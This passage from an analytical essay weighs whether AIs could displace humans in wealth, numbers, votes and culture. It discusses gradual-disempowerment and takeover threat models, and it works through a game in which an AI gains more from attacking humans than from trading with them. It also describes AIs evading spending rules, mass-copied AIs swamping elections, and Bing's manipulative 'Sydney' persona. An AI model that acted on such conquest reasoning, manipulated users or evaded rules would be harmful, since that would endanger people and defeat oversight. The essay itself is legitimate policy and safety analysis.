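They conclude that a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) distinguishes this claim from the prediction that the labour share will fall to zero. Barnett's argument requires less than such a tax, because a tax can keep people well fed and housed while leaving inequality extreme.

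Another of their suggestions would affect the growth rates directly. Governments could require the owners of large fortunes to spend a minimum fraction each year, as the United States already requires of charitable foundations. If AIs in the example had to spend 10 percent of their wealth every year, that wealth would grow at 5 percent instead of 15, and the human share would stay the same. AIs would look for ways around such a rule, for instance by spending on research that later made them richer.

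The form of the payments also matters. Imas shares the worry that people who live on government cheques would depend too much on the state. He sees an advantage in universal basic capital, which gives everyone shares that they own outright. Those shares would take years to produce much income, and the government might pick the wrong companies. Shareholders would still depend on courts to protect their property, but they wouldn't need a new vote each year to get paid.

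### Who accepts a smaller share

Barnett accepts a shrinking human share of the economy as long as the change is peaceful in his sense, which rules out theft and mass impoverishment. As a utilitarian, he also gives weight to AIs' preferences, so he wouldn't regard wealth that AIs spend on their own projects as wasted.

Salib and Goldstein set no minimum share either. Salib has compared humans to South Korea, which grew rich by trading with the even richer United States. He can imagine AIs owning almost all property while people are immensely wealthy by today's standards. They do require that AIs continue to gain from trading with humans. Assadi thinks people could do well even after their labour had lost all value, as long as AIs respected their investments.

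Kulveit and colleagues object even to the version in which people grow richer. In year 100 of the example, people are 148 times richer than at the start but control only 0.4 percent of the world's wealth. Kulveit and colleagues would count the other 99.6 percent as potential humanity had lost. Barnett's judgment would depend on what the AIs were doing with it.

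## Would humans become a minority, and would it matter?

AIs could outnumber humans long before they owned most of the world's wealth. A couple needs nine months to have a baby and about two decades to raise it, whereas anyone with a trained model can start another copy as soon as they have a spare computer and the electricity to run it.

### How fast could AIs multiply?

If a copy of a digital mind (an AI that might have experiences and wishes of its own) earns more than its computer costs, the surplus can pay for another computer to run another copy. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) predict that digital minds could multiply as much this way in a fraction of a human lifetime as humans would in several centuries. They expect natural resources to limit the growth eventually.

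Copying also makes AIs easy to replace. A company can delete an old AI and immediately run the newest version on the same computer. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could make this routine. A large AI population might then consist mostly of mature minds that were created recently and would soon be deleted.

Estimates of how many AIs the world can run today are rough. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates 6.8 million for early 2026. It assumes each "employee" works a 40-hour week and writes about 58 million tokens (fragments of words) a month, at 100 a second. One of its three methods divides the AI industry's revenue, about $90 billion a year, by the cost of one such employee. This method measures how much AI work customers pay for, which may be well below what the hardware could do.

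In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimated how many AIs the next generation of hardware could run. They started with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because a shortage of this memory limits the production of AI chips. They calculated how many advanced chips the memory would supply, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model.

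Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates 33 to 171 million agents if they all use the most capable models. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Li and Bye get about 1.9 billion. Because agents can run through nights and weekends, 1.9 billion of them could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees, though the quality of their work varies. Delays in building data centres could keep some of the chips from running until after 2027.

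The world has a little over 8 billion people, so humans would outnumber 1.9 billion agents by more than four to one. But the human population grows by less than 1 percent a year, whereas the capacity to run agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. At that pace, 1.9 billion agents would grow to outnumber humans in about a year, and 33 million would do so in under four. The pace may well slow, since sustaining it requires building more chip factories and power stations.

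All these figures depend on how much computing one AI worker needs. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gave an earlier estimate for OpenAI alone. That estimate falls about 500-fold, to around 100,000, if each worker needs as much computing as the human brain does by one common estimate.

### What counts as one AI?

None of these agents is a legal person, and most people wouldn't call a session of a programming tool a member of society. Humans become a minority only if AIs count as members, and the number of AIs then depends on whether we count sessions or models. If the world's computers were running 100 million sessions of ten different models at any moment, the count would be 100 million by session and ten by model.

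| What counts as one AI | How many there are | Are humans a minority? |
|---|---|---|
| A model | 10 | No |
| A running copy | 100 million | No |
| An agent with its own memory | 9.6 billion, if each runs for 15 minutes a day | Yes |
| A legal person | As many as the law recognises | Depends on the law |

Counting models gives a very small number, but it treats millions of copies as one individual even when they work for rival companies and have no information about one another.

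Counting running copies has the opposite problem. If each session counted as a new person who lived for an hour, the computers in this example would produce 876 billion people a year, nearly all of whom would be dead by the end of the year. That total is several times the number of humans who have ever lived.

An agent with its own memory is closer to what we usually mean by a person, because it can remember a promise and keep it next month. Such an agent needn't run all the time. If a personal assistant works for 15 minutes a day, the hardware for one continuous session can support 96 assistants. Humans would therefore become a minority soonest if we counted agents this way, and that could happen without any new chips.

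But memories can also be copied. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities. The law already holds a woman of sixty to a contract she signed at thirty, and two copies made this morning may be more alike than she and her younger self are.

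Legal persons are easier to count, because they are defined by law. Delaware has about a million residents and more than two million registered companies and similar entities, so humans are already a minority of its legal persons. Few people object, because companies don't vote in state elections or collect welfare.

A headcount also doesn't measure how fast minds run. Shulman and Bostrom think AIs with humanlike abilities could eventually think at least thousands of times faster than people. Ten million minds running a thousand times faster would live through 10 billion years of experience in each calendar year, more than all of humanity does. Someone who cares about how much experience a population has might therefore consider humans a minority even when they far outnumber AIs.

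Being outnumbered is different from mattering less as an individual. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human can from the same resources, and they list fast copying as one way such beings could arise. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that copying makes a group larger but doesn't make any member better at turning resources into well-being. The objection seems right, but it doesn't remove the problem for humans. A billion AIs, each with the same moral claims as a person, could still outweigh a million people when both groups needed the same electricity.

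### Votes, payments and property

Numbers matter most under a rule of one vote per person. Suppose 100 million people vote on a law, with 40 million in favour and 60 million against. Its backers could reverse the result by running just over 20 million copies of an AI that supports it. If each copy cost a dollar to run long enough to vote, the total would be about $20 million, less than the cost of many US Senate campaigns.

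Something similar has happened on a small scale with companies. Newark, Delaware, let companies that owned property there vote in a 2018 referendum, and one property manager cast 31 votes through companies he controlled. The city later changed its rules.

If each copy of an AI could vote, whoever could afford the most copies would win. At first that would probably be a rich person or a company, so AI votes could take power away from most humans before any AI had political aims of its own. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds.

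Public payments to AIs would create a different incentive to make more of them. Suppose a country of 100 million people pays everyone $20,000 a year, or $2 trillion in total, and then extends the payment to AIs that cost $600 a year to run. Each new copy brings in $19,400 more than it costs. Five million copies would add $100 billion to the bill, and making more would still be profitable. In a comment on *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Finnveden said that someone could bankrupt the state by generating an arbitrary number of AIs. He concluded that a state could offer AIs a basic income only if it controlled how many of them people made, which would leave it to decide which AIs to create and endow with money.

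Dividing the same $2 trillion equally among everyone, instead of fixing the payment, would keep the state solvent but leave its citizens with far too little to live on. Copying would remain profitable until the payment fell to $600. By then there would be about 3.3 billion recipients, and humans would get 3 percent of the money. Shulman and Bostrom add that dividing the money by how much good it does would also favour AIs, because an amount that kept a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

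If AIs have only private law rights, their numbers have little direct effect. If an AI with $1 million makes 999 copies of itself and shares the money equally, each of the thousand AIs has $1,000, and humans' share of all wealth doesn't change. Similarly, splitting a block of company shares among more owners doesn't give the block more votes.

More copies could still affect humans indirectly, by pushing down wages or using more land and power. But being outnumbered would put humans at much less risk if AIs had only the private law rights that Salib and Goldstein propose than if they also had votes or welfare. That protection would last only as long as AIs had no vote. Shulman and Bostrom note that under ordinary democratic principles, an AI supermajority would control public payments and the system of property rights.

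### Limits on copying

Shulman and Bostrom look for rules that people would also accept for humans. They imagine that anyone could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Some people would have enormous numbers of children they couldn't support, and governments would surely limit how fast people could reproduce. Prospective parents might have to put down a bond large enough to meet each child's needs, or apply for one of a fixed number of permits. If people could also duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that nobody could win an election by making voting clones. For example, someone who made copies might have to share a single vote with them.

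Bostrom and Shulman argue that if such limits would be fair to humans with these abilities, similar limits may be fair to AIs that actually have them. This is a good reply to the charge that restricting AI reproduction is simply prejudice against machines. They hold that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. But they say that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, and that the law might, for instance, limit the political power of copies made illegally.

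The proposals solve different problems. A bond would protect the welfare budget, but a rich AI could pay it for many copies and still win elections if every copy had a vote. Vote-sharing would remove the political reward for copying, since a thousand copies would have a thousandth of a vote each. It would seem less fair after ten years if the copies had led separate lives and disagreed about politics. It also wouldn't stop someone from building a thousand slightly different AIs and claiming that none was a copy of another. A permit system could deal with both problems, but someone would have to decide who got the permits.

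Enforcement could be intrusive. People could make or mistreat digital minds unseen on a private computer, so Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to monitor any hardware capable of running them. They suggest that an AI inspector could search a computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then erase its own memory of everything else.

Salib and Goldstein object to reproductive rights for AIs on grounds of human safety. The US Supreme Court has called reproduction "one of the basic civil rights of man", but Salib and Goldstein point out that the effort and expense of raising children limit how many children people have, and that nothing similar would limit AIs. They worry more about AIs acting together than about humans being a minority. An AI that could easily coordinate with vast numbers of its own copies might gain more from fighting humans than from trading with them,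 and private law rights could then stop protecting humans.

They think denying AIs the right to reproduce wouldn't necessarily wrong them in the way it would wrong humans. Reproduction matters enormously to many people, but an AI might not value it for its own sake. Salib has argued elsewhere that AIs may have reasons not to copy themselves.

Denying AIs a right to reproduce wouldn't stop companies from copying them. Companies do nearly all the copying now, and they would have reason to continue if the copies earned money. A government that wanted to control the number of AI persons would also have to limit copying by companies, or not grant personhood automatically to every running AI.

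Shulman and Bostrom more ambitiously suggest that society accept that humans will be a minority and design the majority. Society could fill the world with flourishing digital minds that want to preserve human rights and property, and that would build their successors to want the same. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to the protection societies already give to minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. They think such a world would be so rich that humans could do extremely well with 0.01 percent of all resources.

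They are uneasy about engineering minds to agree to an arrangement in advance, because many people would object to genetically engineering children's attitudes in the same way. Barnett's story of parents who order a child designed to serve them is a harsher version of that objection. The cases differ somewhat, since an AI that respected human property could otherwise live as it liked, but in both someone else has chosen what the new mind will want.

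### Is it like immigration?

Barnett compares the arrival of AIs to immigration rather than an invasion, to argue that humans could become a smaller share of the population without anyone being hurt. The economic part of the comparison is fairly sound, because gains from trade don't depend on the other party being human. But AIs differ from immigrants in ways that affect what happens as their numbers grow.

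Immigrants are human and need clean air, edible food and hospitals as much as natives do, so an immigrant majority would have its own reasons to vote for these things. Shulman and Bostrom note that pollution, disease and bad weather needn't harm digital minds. An AI majority might protect the air out of kindness or because it had promised to, but it wouldn't suffer if the air became polluted.

If immigration makes natives a minority, that may be only temporary, because immigrants' children grow up in the country, often marry people whose families have lived there for generations, and usually come to count as natives themselves. Humans and AIs can't have children together, so the two groups would stay distinct unless people merged with machines.

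A country that admits immigrants equal to 1 percent of its population each year has decades to build houses and reconsider the policy. Unlike immigrants, AIs can be copied, so the same growth could take an afternoon if the hardware were available.

Turning away prospective immigrants may leave them in poverty or danger, whereas deciding not to create an AI leaves no AI worse off. Humans therefore have more freedom to limit the number of AIs than to close a border, provided they act before the AIs exist. If existing AIs are moral patients, deleting them to restore a human majority would be far worse than refusing someone a visa.

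Some historical cases, such as Texas, fall between Barnett's two examples. Mexico invited American settlers into Texas in the 1820s. By 1830 Americans outnumbered the Mexican residents, and the Mexican government tried to ban further immigration from the United States. In 1836 Texas declared independence and won it in a war. The settlers had arrived mostly in peace, but their numbers made the later use of force possible.

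The United Arab Emirates is a more encouraging case for humans. Its citizens make up little more than a tenth of the population, yet they keep political control and most of the oil wealth. Foreign workers can earn money and own some kinds of property, but they can't vote and few become citizens. AIs with private law rights but no political rights would be in a similar position. However, the system relies partly on the government's power to deport people, which would be hard to use against AIs stronger than the police. Human rights groups have also long criticised how employers there treat migrant workers, and an AI majority with no vote might have similar complaints.

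Barnett wants whatever mix of freedoms and restrictions would produce the most welfare for humans and AIs together, which could include limits on copying AIs. But if AIs made up 99 percent of a society and each counted as much as a person, the policy with the highest total welfare would usually be the one that suited AIs, so humans would need some guarantee that didn't depend on the total.

### Other uses of the word "replacement"

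In demography, "replacement" has a meaning almost opposite to the one in debates about AI. Replacement-level fertility is the birth rate at which a population maintains its size from one generation to the next, about 2.1 children per woman in countries where few children die. Demographers also use the term "replacement migration" for the immigration a country would need to offset low birth rates and an ageing population.

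The "Great Replacement" is a conspiracy theory named by the French writer Renaud Camus in 2011. It claims that elites are deliberately replacing white Europeans with non-white immigrants. The gunman who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 used the phrase as the title of his manifesto.

People who say that AIs may replace humanity mean all humans, of every ethnicity, and they needn't believe in a secret plot. Their opponents have published their proposals openly. The word "replacement" can still make concern about AI sound like hostility to foreigners, particularly when Barnett's comparison puts AIs in the position of immigrants. It can also mislead readers about Barnett. He uses immigration as an example of a change that can benefit natives, but someone who knows the word from the conspiracy theory could think he is saying that immigrants replace them.

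## Could humans keep their rights and wealth but lose their culture?

Culture is what people learn from one another, including languages, songs, recipes, manners and beliefs about right and wrong. Nobody owns most of it, so people could keep all their property and votes while AIs took over their culture. Someone might live in a comfortable house, vote in every election, and spend each evening with stories that AIs had written and chosen.

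### Making, selecting and passing on

Of the three parts of cultural displacement, AIs taking over creative work is the easiest to notice and probably the least serious. As long as people still decide which songs to play at weddings and teach their children, a song written by an AI will last only if people like it.

Selection has more influence over what lasts. Search engines, social media feeds and publishers determine which works people come across, and algorithms already do much of this selection. Musicians and video makers adapt their work to suit the algorithms. For now, companies choose what these algorithms reward, usually human attention.

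If AIs became the main audience, a work could become famous without any human having seen it. AIs would remember it, discuss it and teach it to newer AIs, and human artists might start catering to AI tastes because most of their income would come from AIs. An early form of this already exists. Language models learn from the web, so anyone who publishes a page is also writing for future models.

### Why culture has had to keep people alive

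Kulveit and colleagues compare culture to biological evolution. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have all needed human minds to carry them. Some, such as methods of preserving food, spread because they help people. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. A custom that badly damages its community tends to disappear, because that community loses out to others.

The Shakers, an American religious sect, are an extreme example. They forbade sex and relied on converts and adopted children. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful now. But this limit on harmful customs is loose. Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for centuries, and it lasted because families who practised it could still raise children.

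AI could remove even this loose limit. Once AIs can create, choose, remember and teach ideas, an idea can spread without any human believing it. It will do well if AIs understand it easily, pass it on easily or benefit from it, even if it harms humans.

Kulveit and colleagues see an early case in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread largely through people who found it fascinating, which weakens the example.

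AIs could also speed up cultural change. People took years to learn to distrust spam email, but AIs might test thousands of conspiracy theories or addictive entertainments and spread the most effective ones before people learn to resist them.

In the milder future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes but has little influence. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. The comparison describes where humans might end up better than how they would get there. Governments took Indigenous land and sent children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages, whereas AIs might marginalise human culture just by producing things people preferred. In the severe future, people can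 no longer follow the culture around them, or they become recruits in ideological battles that AIs sustain.

AI culture currently depends on money from human customers. The companies that pay to run AIs need those customers, so a model whose output appealed only to other models would soon lose its funding. Legal coexistence could end this dependence, because an AI with its own income could pay for whatever art or ideas it liked, including ones that no human wanted. AI culture could then continue without human support, though this wouldn't make it hostile to people.

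### How much of the web AIs write

Researchers have measured how text is produced much better than they have measured other parts of culture. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used software that detects patterns typical of AI writing, and corrected for its errors partly by checking how often it flagged pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. They estimate that 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by AI. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025.

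*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at newly published websites from the Internet Archive. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower share of AI-written text in a random sample of 10,000 English pages from the same archive.

| Researchers | What they sampled | Share with AI text |
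|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, by mid-2025 | About 35% |

The two estimates for all English pages differ more than threefold, even though both teams used the same detector. Bestvater and colleagues counted only pages that the detector flagged as having significant signs of AI authorship, while Visokay and colleagues adjusted for AI text it missed and excluded very short pages. These differences may not explain the whole gap, so the true share is uncertain. The estimates for newer pages agree more closely, but Pew Research Center, which published the lower estimate,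 notes that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date and that these are not a random subset.

AI text is less common on the sites most central to the web. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6 percent of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union, and on 27.5 percent of pages in the least central group, which consists largely of sites for small businesses, local groups and individuals. The share was about 6 percent on American government and university sites.

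Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether AI is making the web more uniform. Websites with AI text were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other websites, and they scored about twice as high for positive tone. The researchers found no significant loss of factual accuracy or variety in writing style, although 83 percent of the American adults they surveyed thought individual styles were disappearing. They had only 33 monthly samples, so they could have missed a moderate decline.

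All these studies count an advertisement for a roofing firm the same as a novel. They also include pages that a person wrote and an AI tidied up. In most cases a person presumably still decided to publish the page, and other people decided whether to read it.

There is less evidence about selection. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* reports that 60 percent of US adults sometimes read the AI summaries above search results. The AI that writes a summary also selects which facts go into it, but the survey doesn't show how often people read further.

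### How AI changes the way people talk

Changes in writing can't show whether people have absorbed an AI's habits, because they may have pasted in its words. Unscripted speech is a better test. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined 824,634 podcast episodes for words that ChatGPT favours, in a dataset that now runs to April 2026. To estimate how use of these words would have changed without ChatGPT, they compared them with words that it doesn't favour but that had previously followed similar trends.

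Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44 percent more common in science and technology podcasts than this estimate predicted. It later fell to 15 percent below the prediction, around the time people began to see it as a sign of AI writing and newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than predicted.

In an experiment by the same researchers, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for each object, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 players had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

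*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), another study of unscripted speech, leaves open whether the spread of such words reflects people's use of AI tools or a change in human language. The experiment supports the second explanation, at least over a few minutes. But the effect was about as large as the one people have on each other in conversation. Picking up new words is also much less than losing a culture, and English survived absorbing thousands of French words after the Norman Conquest.

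AI may also help one human culture displace another. Fortune (2025) reports a Cornell study finding that AI may be making Indian English speakers' writing sound more American.

### When people ask an AI how to live

People also learn norms by asking for advice, which they used to get mainly from relatives, friends and priests. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values.

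The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm by having another Claude model rate the conversations. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential for false beliefs, as when the AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. Severe potential for users to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

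About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development. In a separate set of conversations, users rated those with this potential more favorably than average. Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048 percent of the December conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018 percent, they had acted against their values, for example by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it.

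These low rates are reassuring about delusion and dependence, but less so about cultural displacement, which could happen through good conversations. If a girl learned history, manners and her grandmother's songs from a patient and accurate AI, none of those conversations would count as disempowering, but the AI would have taken over her grandmother's role.

Sharma and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage in which people working with AI assistants outcompete people working alone. If the assistants gradually changed what their users expressed, important cultural work could drift away from human values even while humans were still credited as its creators.

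None of this research covers AIs with tastes of their own or works meant for an audience of AIs. Today's models learned from human writing and serve human customers. We can therefore learn from these measurements that AIs are making more of our culture and influencing how we speak, but not what superintelligent AIs would do with a culture they no longer shared with us.

### Hanson on changing values

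The economist Robin Hanson thinks people are wrong to treat AI as a special threat to human values. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that for at least ten thousand years humans have inherited most of what shapes their behaviour through culture rather than DNA. Developers are now giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and a love of music, and he expects AIs to pass these on to the AIs they build. He concludes that AIs will be our descendants, and compares opposing them to keeping everyone on Earth for fear that people who settled in space would eventually dominate.

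In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) criticises a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He thinks their arguments "prove way too much", because nobody can predict what distant human descendants will want either, and if unpredictable values were enough to condemn AIs, they would be enough to condemn those descendants too. He adds that human culture would change quickly even without AI and that human desires are quite pliable.

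He is right that change alone is not a special loss. A medieval monk would be appalled by how few Europeans now go to church, but most Europeans don't consider that a reason to go back.

However, in every earlier change of values, the new beliefs had to make sense to people who began life helpless, grew up among other people, fell ill and knew they would die. That may be why readers can still understand Priam, who begs for his son's body in the *Iliad*, after more than two and a half thousand years. AIs needn't have any of these experiences. Hanson can answer that they learn about grief from human writing, which is a good reply for AIs trained mainly on human work but less convincing for later AIs that learn mostly from one another.

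Some of Hanson's critics say AI values would change faster than human ones. He replies that the number of events the main participants experience matters more than clock time. But humans would still experience the change in clock time. If AIs thought thousands of times faster than people, AI culture could go through centuries' worth of change while one child grew up, and the child would have to live in the resulting culture.

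Hanson thinks some cultural change is harmful. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an episode of Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, he warns that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that once made civilisations robust. On that view, keeping humans in charge of culture wouldn't guarantee that it stayed healthy.

### What the law could protect

Barnett compares AI with immigration and accepts some loss of cultural influence. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on free speech for AIs, although that right would strongly affect how far AIs could publish and persuade on their own behalf.

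Private law rights would give human culture only limited protection. People could keep their theatres, temples and printing presses, and copyright would stop others from copying their works for a time. But nobody owns a language or a wedding custom, and nobody can sue others for abandoning one. The same rights would also let a rich AI buy publishing houses and commission whatever it liked.

The Amish show how a small group can preserve its culture within a much larger one. They own their farms, run their own schools and still speak a German dialect. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional right to religious freedom allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Humans might keep their customs in a similar way, but they might also have as little influence over the wider culture as the Amish have over the rest of American culture.

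Governments could do more, though this would restrict free expression somewhat. Dolezal and colleagues recommend cryptographic records that prove a person made a work, along with search and recommendation systems that favour varied, human-made work. They think detection software may become less reliable, and its results can already harm writers. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The story's author denies using AI.

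Proof of origin could help an honest author in that position. But if it became compulsory, it might expose dissidents who need to write anonymously and penalise people who use AI to write in a second language. Dolezal and colleagues list several groups who benefit from AI text, including these second-language writers.

Quotas would act on selection more directly. Canada has required radio stations to play a minimum share of Canadian music since the 1970s, and a government could set a similar minimum for human-made work. Officials would then tell broadcasters what to play and have to decide how much AI help a musician could accept and still qualify. Banning AIs from publishing would go further, but it would stop people from reading what they want and, if the AIs were moral patients, silence beings with interests of their own.

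Governments can fund human teachers, artists and language classes without restricting anyone's speech, but they can't make people take an interest. In Wales, the share of people who spoke Welsh fell from about half in 1901 to under a fifth in 1991. Compulsory lessons and a publicly funded television channel have probably helped keep the share near that level since.

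## Does one kind of replacement lead to the others?

In principle, humans could lose most of their wealth, their political power or their culture and keep everything else. Critics of legal coexistence doubt that the losses would stop there. They expect AIs that own most of the wealth to gain control of the law, which would then stop protecting humans. Humans would end up unable to feed or defend themselves, and eventually go extinct. If the critics are right, anyone who accepts a shrinking share of resources is also accepting these later losses without intending to.

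### From a smaller share to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of how one kind of replacement could lead to the others. They argue that once economies, states and cultures no longer depend on human work and thought, people lose much of their ability to steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. People could eventually have so little influence that they could not even feed themselves, although no AI had plotted against them.

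They argue briefly that the loss of influence "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", because it would be global and permanent and because people need substantial resources to flourish. They don't estimate how likely this is.

Some of the writers they cite go further. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered a future in which competition from fast-multiplying AIs makes necessities too expensive for humans, who may also be too weak to defend their property. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described industries that together sustain an economy without people. If they had no human customers or workers, these industries would lose nothing by poisoning the water. In 2024 Critch gave an additional 50 percent chance to humanity gradually ceding control and dying out through pollution, resource depletion or war, with the last humans most likely dying in the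 2040s.

The steps in the chain have very different amounts of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A smaller share leads to a loss of political power | Argued in detail: wealth buys influence, and governments respond less to people they don't need |
| A loss of political power leads the law to stop protecting humans | Partly argued: taking away people's rights would cost a government less, but it would still need a reason to do so |
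| Without the law's protection, humans suffer absolute disempowerment | Argued in outline: AIs could take or outbid people for land, energy and materials |
| Absolute disempowerment leads to extinction | Mostly assumed |

AIs could outbid people for land while obeying every law, so people could become poor even if the law holds. The step to extinction is the weakest, because people need far fewer resources to survive than to flourish. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island have no say in India's government and no part in its economy, yet they survive, partly because India forbids outsiders to approach. People can therefore live without any influence over a much stronger society, though their survival may depend on that society choosing to leave them alone. Extinction would require something that reaches even the most remote communities, such as a poisoned atmosphere or deliberate killing.

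### How the economy, culture and the state weaken one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, the state and public opinion can do harm as easily as good, so humans who lost control of the economy could not count on using the other two to win it back. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence legislation and public attitudes to smoking. States have seized people's property and then used their control of information to make the seizure look legitimate.

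An attempt to repair one system can also put more strain on another. Taxing AI wealth and distributing the revenue, for instance, protects people's incomes but leaves them dependent on the state. If AIs flood the public with propaganda, the state can regulate what people publish, but it may use the same power to silence its critics. Giving voters more direct control would make the state more responsive to them, but also more vulnerable to AIs that influence what they believe.

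The same pressures also act on all three systems. Companies already lobby against AI regulation, states compete to develop the technology, and some people are trying to reduce the stigma against relationships with AIs. It is therefore risky to treat the systems as independent safeguards. With a 50 percent chance of failure each, all three would fail 12.5 percent of the time if their failures were independent, but 50 percent of the time if they always failed together.

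None of this shows that they will fail. In the tobacco case, scientists, campaigners and governments eventually fought back, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from over 40 percent in 1965 to about 12 percent. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments still needed healthy workers and the votes of people who had lost relatives to cancer.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a similar feedback loop, in which governments focus on visible crises, leave more decisions to AI, and gradually lose the staff who could have handled slower problems. In the simulation, human institutions decline past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if people can contest AI decisions and governments reserve attention for high-impact problems. These figures illustrate how such a loop could behave, but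 they are weak evidence of how long real governments would have.

### When does trade pay better than conquest?

The chain could stop if AIs did better by trading with humans than by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein make this case with a game. If one side attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 units of value and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If both trade honestly, each gets only 3. But an attack ends the game, while honest traders can trade again in the next round. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade, slightly more than from a successful attack.

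The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends on how much the players value the future. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which means counting later gains for less than immediate ones. They say that with discounting, trade would generally just need more rounds to come out ahead. That is true only at low discount rates. If each round is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, even endless trade has a limited total value, which may be less than 5,000.

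| Discount per round | Most that endless trade can be worth | Rounds until trade beats attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 1,667 |
| 0.02% | 15,000 | 2,028 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | Never |

The AI would prefer trade only if it discounted future payoffs by less than 0.06 percent per round. If a round lasts a day, this is about 20 percent a year, so even a fairly impatient AI would prefer trade. If a round lasts a month, it is only 0.7 percent a year. A risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. If an AI saw a 1 in 1,000 chance each round that humans would permanently cancel its rights, it could expect only 3,000 from trade.

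Salib and Goldstein also say that cooperation emerges only if the game has no fixed end. A player who knows which round is the last loses no future trade by attacking in it. The other player can foresee this and has reason to attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning can apply to each earlier round, back to the first.

Their payoffs may make peace look easier than it is. An attacker ends with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. In the three-round example in their appendix, an attack yields 10 in total and three rounds of trade yield 12, so both sides cooperate to the end. If the attacker could keep its earlier earnings, it could trade twice for 8, attack in the last round for another 10, and finish with 18.

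With that change, the number of rounds already played wouldn't matter. An AI with 10,000 profitable rounds behind it and only 1,000 ahead would gain by attacking, because 3,000 from future trade is less than 5,000 from conquest. This is a serious problem if AIs can foresee the end of humans' comparative advantage. The 5,000 must also include everything an AI could ever produce with the resources it captured. If those resources would earn it another 3 a round, trade would always be worth less than conquest.

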